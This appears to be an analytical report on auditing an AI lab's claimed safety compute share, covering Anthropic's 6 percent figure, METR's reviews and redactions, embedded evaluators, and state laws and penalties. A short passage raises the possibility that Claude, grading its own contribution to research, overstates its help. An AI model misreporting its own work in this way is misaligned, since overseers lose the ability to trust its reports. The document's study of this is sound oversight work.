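A lab's R&D compute can change abruptly, so safety's share can rise or fall even if the safety researchers' work doesn't change. Suppose a lab normally uses 100 units of compute a week for R&D, including 6 for safety. If a large training run adds 50 units, safety's share falls to 4 percent. If a training run ends and R&D drops to 60 units, the share rises to 10 percent.

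A lab that measured ten weeks and published only the highest result would mislead readers with a true number. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but an auditor could rule it out only with figures for other weeks or evidence that the company chose the dates in advance. The exact start and end times also matter because July 13 and July 20 were both Mondays, so the period was either exactly a week or eight days with an extra working day.

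An auditor could estimate a lab's average safety share for the year from a random sample of weeks. Suppose the weekly share has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of weeks fall within 1.5 points of the yearly average. If the share is 6 percent in one randomly chosen week, the yearly average could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent. An average over eight randomly chosen weeks would usually be within about one point of the true figure.

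The July estimate is still useful as a baseline. If Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same definition and base, outsiders can see whether the share is rising, even if they think the definition is too generous. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if AI companies coordinate a slowdown, and a baseline is needed to detect that change.

### Setting it beside OpenAI's 20 percent

Anthropic's 6 percent figure and the percentage OpenAI promised in 2023 measure such different things that comparing them is meaningless, even though the first is less than a third of the second.

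| | OpenAI's 20 percent | Anthropic's 6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A promise about future use | An estimate of past use |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | Safety work |
| Base | All compute secured by July 2023 | Compute used for AI R&D |
| Period | Four years | About one week |

The difference in base alone could make 6 percent a larger amount of compute than 20 percent. In the earlier example, a lab's yearly compute starts at 100 units and triples every year, reaching 2,700 units in the fourth year. If half of that goes to R&D and safety gets 6 percent of that half, safety receives 81 units that year. A pledge of 20 percent of the original 100 units, repeated every year, would require only 80 units over all four years.

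The difference in purpose could instead make the pledge the larger commitment. If only a tenth of the first lab's safety work concerned superintelligence, it would have used 8 units on that problem in the fourth year, less than half of the 20 units due under the pledge. To find out which company does more, an auditor would need both companies' GPU-hours for the same kind of work over the same months.

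### How Claude rated its own share of the research

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI R&D in August 2026 is an example of an internal record that AI helped create. The company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

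IT之家 reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it. The share of work that Claude led had been under 1 percent in February.

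Using a separate model as the grader is better than letting one model grade its own findings, but it gives less protection than a second human team would, because two versions of Claude may share blind spots. If Claude tends to overstate the importance of its help, the grader may accept the overstatement. Written records also capture research incompletely. An AI agent leaves a full transcript, while two people who settle a project's direction over lunch may leave no record.

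The 26 percent also depends on how the company weights the categories. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26 percent would be about 98 of them, but those 98 might take up half of the researchers' working time or only a tenth. The boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" matters too, because AI collaborates on at least 64 percent of the work without leading it. If a stricter or looser grader moved a tenth of that work across the boundary, the result would change by more than six points.

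An auditor could test the ratings by drawing perhaps 60 categories at random and asking experienced researchers to rate them without seeing Claude's answers. The researchers should come from several teams, since people may underrate the help they get from AI. The auditor could then calculate kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, and examine the categories where the researchers and Claude disagreed.

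A lab that used AI to sort its compute log would need a similar test, because small error rates have large effects on a small category. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 percent of safety compute and wrongly labels 3 percent of all other compute as safety. If the true safety share is *s*, the reported share will be:

0.90*s* + 0.03(1 − *s*)

A reported 6 percent would then mean a true share of only about 3.4 percent. The classifier would label nearly 97 percent of the compute correctly, yet almost half of the compute it labeled as safety would be something else. An auditor should therefore check how often the classifier mislabels capabilities research as safety, not just its overall accuracy.

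### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on November 5, 2026, is the best available example of what an outsider can inspect at a leading lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

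*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR received test scores for unreleased models and could ask researchers to explain them. METR had better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. An auditor of a safety share should also report a range, with one result for each defensible definition and base.

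With the data on training compute, METR could confidently rule out faster growth in that compute as the cause of the acceleration. So Anthropic has already let outsiders examine some of the records that an audit of its safety share would require.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from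 the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was probably true, and no outsider could have found fault with it. A published safety share could mislead in the same way. Suppose a lab internally estimates its share at 3 to 6 percent and publicly reports "up to 6 percent". Only someone who had read the internal document would know that the published figure was the top of the range.

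Bot Mutiny reports that the original plan included a check of how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is not evidence that the 6 percent figure is wrong, since the check may have taken too much time, or verifying the acceleration may have seemed more urgent. But Anthropic had written that outside evaluators would monitor key measurements such as the three it published in September, which included compute allocation. An evaluator who asks for the same check next year therefore has good grounds to expect either the records or a reason for withholding them.

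### Redactions and the right to mention them

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses near the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, some important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

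METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. So readers know that the conclusion relies heavily on evidence they can't see. METR wrote that this made readers depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the information had commercial value and that competitors could use it to speed up their own research.

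That argument is strong for a training method but weaker for a safety share. A competitor would learn very little about building models from the statement "An auditor checked the 6 percent and found it to be between 5 and 7." Total GPU-hours are more sensitive, and a list of projects could reveal what the lab plans to do next. An auditor could keep both confidential and still publish the percentage, the definition, the number of jobs examined and how many were mislabelled.

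METR's terms have varied from one review to the next.

| Work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, published October 20 | The internal risk report only | Any part, or the whole review |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published November 5 | Internal data, documents and interviews | Any non-public information |
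| Embedded evaluation, announced October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Information in narrow categories set in advance |

Broad rights don't always lead to heavy redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. The November assessment came under less restrictive terms but lost most of its best evidence, probably because METR had seen much more the second time. An audit based on compute logs would contain far more confidential detail than either, so the redaction terms would matter more.

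METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a problem for any evaluator that a lab can choose not to invite back.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has promised more permanent access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares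 the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. An evaluator checking a safety share should settle whether compute is one of the categories before starting work, because Anthropic's October announcement uses compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that it can't share with the public.

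Unlike a visitor, an embedded evaluator could watch managers approve a project and read its charter that day, before anyone has a reason to revise it. The evaluator could also request the compute log for the week that just ended, without warning, and ask an engineer why a job was assigned to the safety category while the engineer still remembers.

The main constraint would be time. Suppose it takes one person two days to trace a project from its log entry to its charter and output. A sample of 30 projects would then take 60 working days, or two weeks of full-time work for six people. If Anthropic published its compute allocation every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest labs might, the METR team would have to give up all its other work to verify it. Checking a sample of the same size once a quarter would take less than a sixth of the team's time.

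*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

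Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of the criticism. METR's November report also did not favour the company. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and could decline its requests, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. If Bot Mutiny's account of the dropped compute check is right, this weakness has already affected the safety share.

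Other evaluators may take up some of the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture, a large consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards and conduct alignment assessments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture probably has more experience than METR in going through a large company's records, but none of its listed tasks involves checking how Anthropic divides its compute or staff.

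The investment also raises a question about independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A joint programme of this size isn't ownership, and Accenture has many other clients, but the people running the programme would have a lot to lose if Anthropic ended it. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them.

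### What the accord and the state laws require

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in December. By December 31, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to convene an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

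None of these dated commitments mentions compute, budgets or staff time. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor might still ask for resource records, for example to find out whether the new internal team has enough people. But a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who never examines its compute logs.

The state laws are binding but barely address resources. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover subjects such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance, but not how much compute or staff time goes to safety. The law requires no independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on a framework the developer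 writes. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

| Rule | Outside audit | When it would apply to a safety share |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | If the company includes it in the auditor's work |
| California's SB 53 | None required | If it is in the framework, or if the claim concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk |
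| New York's RAISE Act | None required | Mainly if it is in the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | If the audit tests the framework and the share is in it |

A developer decides how specific to make the promises in its framework. If it promised "adequate resources for safety research", an auditor testing compliance could accept a budget with a line for safety. A promise of "at least 6 percent of R&D GPU-hours each quarter, under the attached definition" would require the auditor to examine the compute log and the classification of jobs.

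A large developer has good reason to choose a vague commitment over a specific one. Under SB 53, it can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so including a specific percentage creates a liability that its competitors can avoid. A developer that regrets its promise can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had been part of such a framework, the company would have had to announce that it was changing the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general.

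SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. METR had to negotiate for something similar. An auditor in 2028 could ask for the unredacted 2026 framework and compare it with the published version.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would include auditing and embedded evaluators. Whether the law would help auditors check what labs label as safety research depends on how specific it was about records. Lifland's proposal for verified compute disclosures addresses the problem more directly, since auditors would check safety R&D as a separate category.

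### What a false figure would cost

The accord's pledges are voluntary, so a company that gave its auditor a false safety share would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with the government. California and New York have laws that set penalties, but neither targets claims about resources.

SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. A claim such as "6 percent of our R&D compute goes to preventing catastrophes" could count as a statement about managing that risk, even if the framework never mentioned it. The law would be harder to apply to a claim about "safety work", because that term might include work on bias or privacy.

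The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a vague definition gives a lab a legal advantage. Suppose a lab reports 6 percent and the state's lawyers calculate 3. If the lab had never defined safety, it could say that it had reasonably counted monitors and refusal training, a defence it would not have if it had published a definition that excluded both.

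California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a leading lab. At the rate in its securities filing, Anthropic spends about $2 million an hour on compute, so a $1 million penalty equals about 30 minutes of computing. Regular disclosures could increase the total. If a lab published a false share every two weeks and a court treated each report as a separate violation, the maximum in California would be $26 million a year.

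A company could have to pay far more under securities law. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration filing without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The compute figures Downing reported from Anthropic's filing can help an auditor check the base of the 6 percent figure, but they don't show how much of the R&D was safety work.

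A false safety share would also have to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Anthropic could argue that investors care about revenue and total costs, and that moving three percentage points of R&D compute from one category to another changes neither. Investors could reply that Amodei says many people chose to work at Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a false claim about those practices could affect hiring and sales.

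A company can defend a figure in a blog post more easily than one in a registration filing. Federal law also prohibits fraud in statements outside such filings, but investors must show that the company knew the figure was false or was reckless about it. Internal records would be the main evidence. If a lab's compute log showed 3 percent, and an email showed that executives had seen that number before they published 6 percent, investors would have a strong case. If nobody at the lab had added up the log, investors would have to prove that publishing a number without checking it was reckless.
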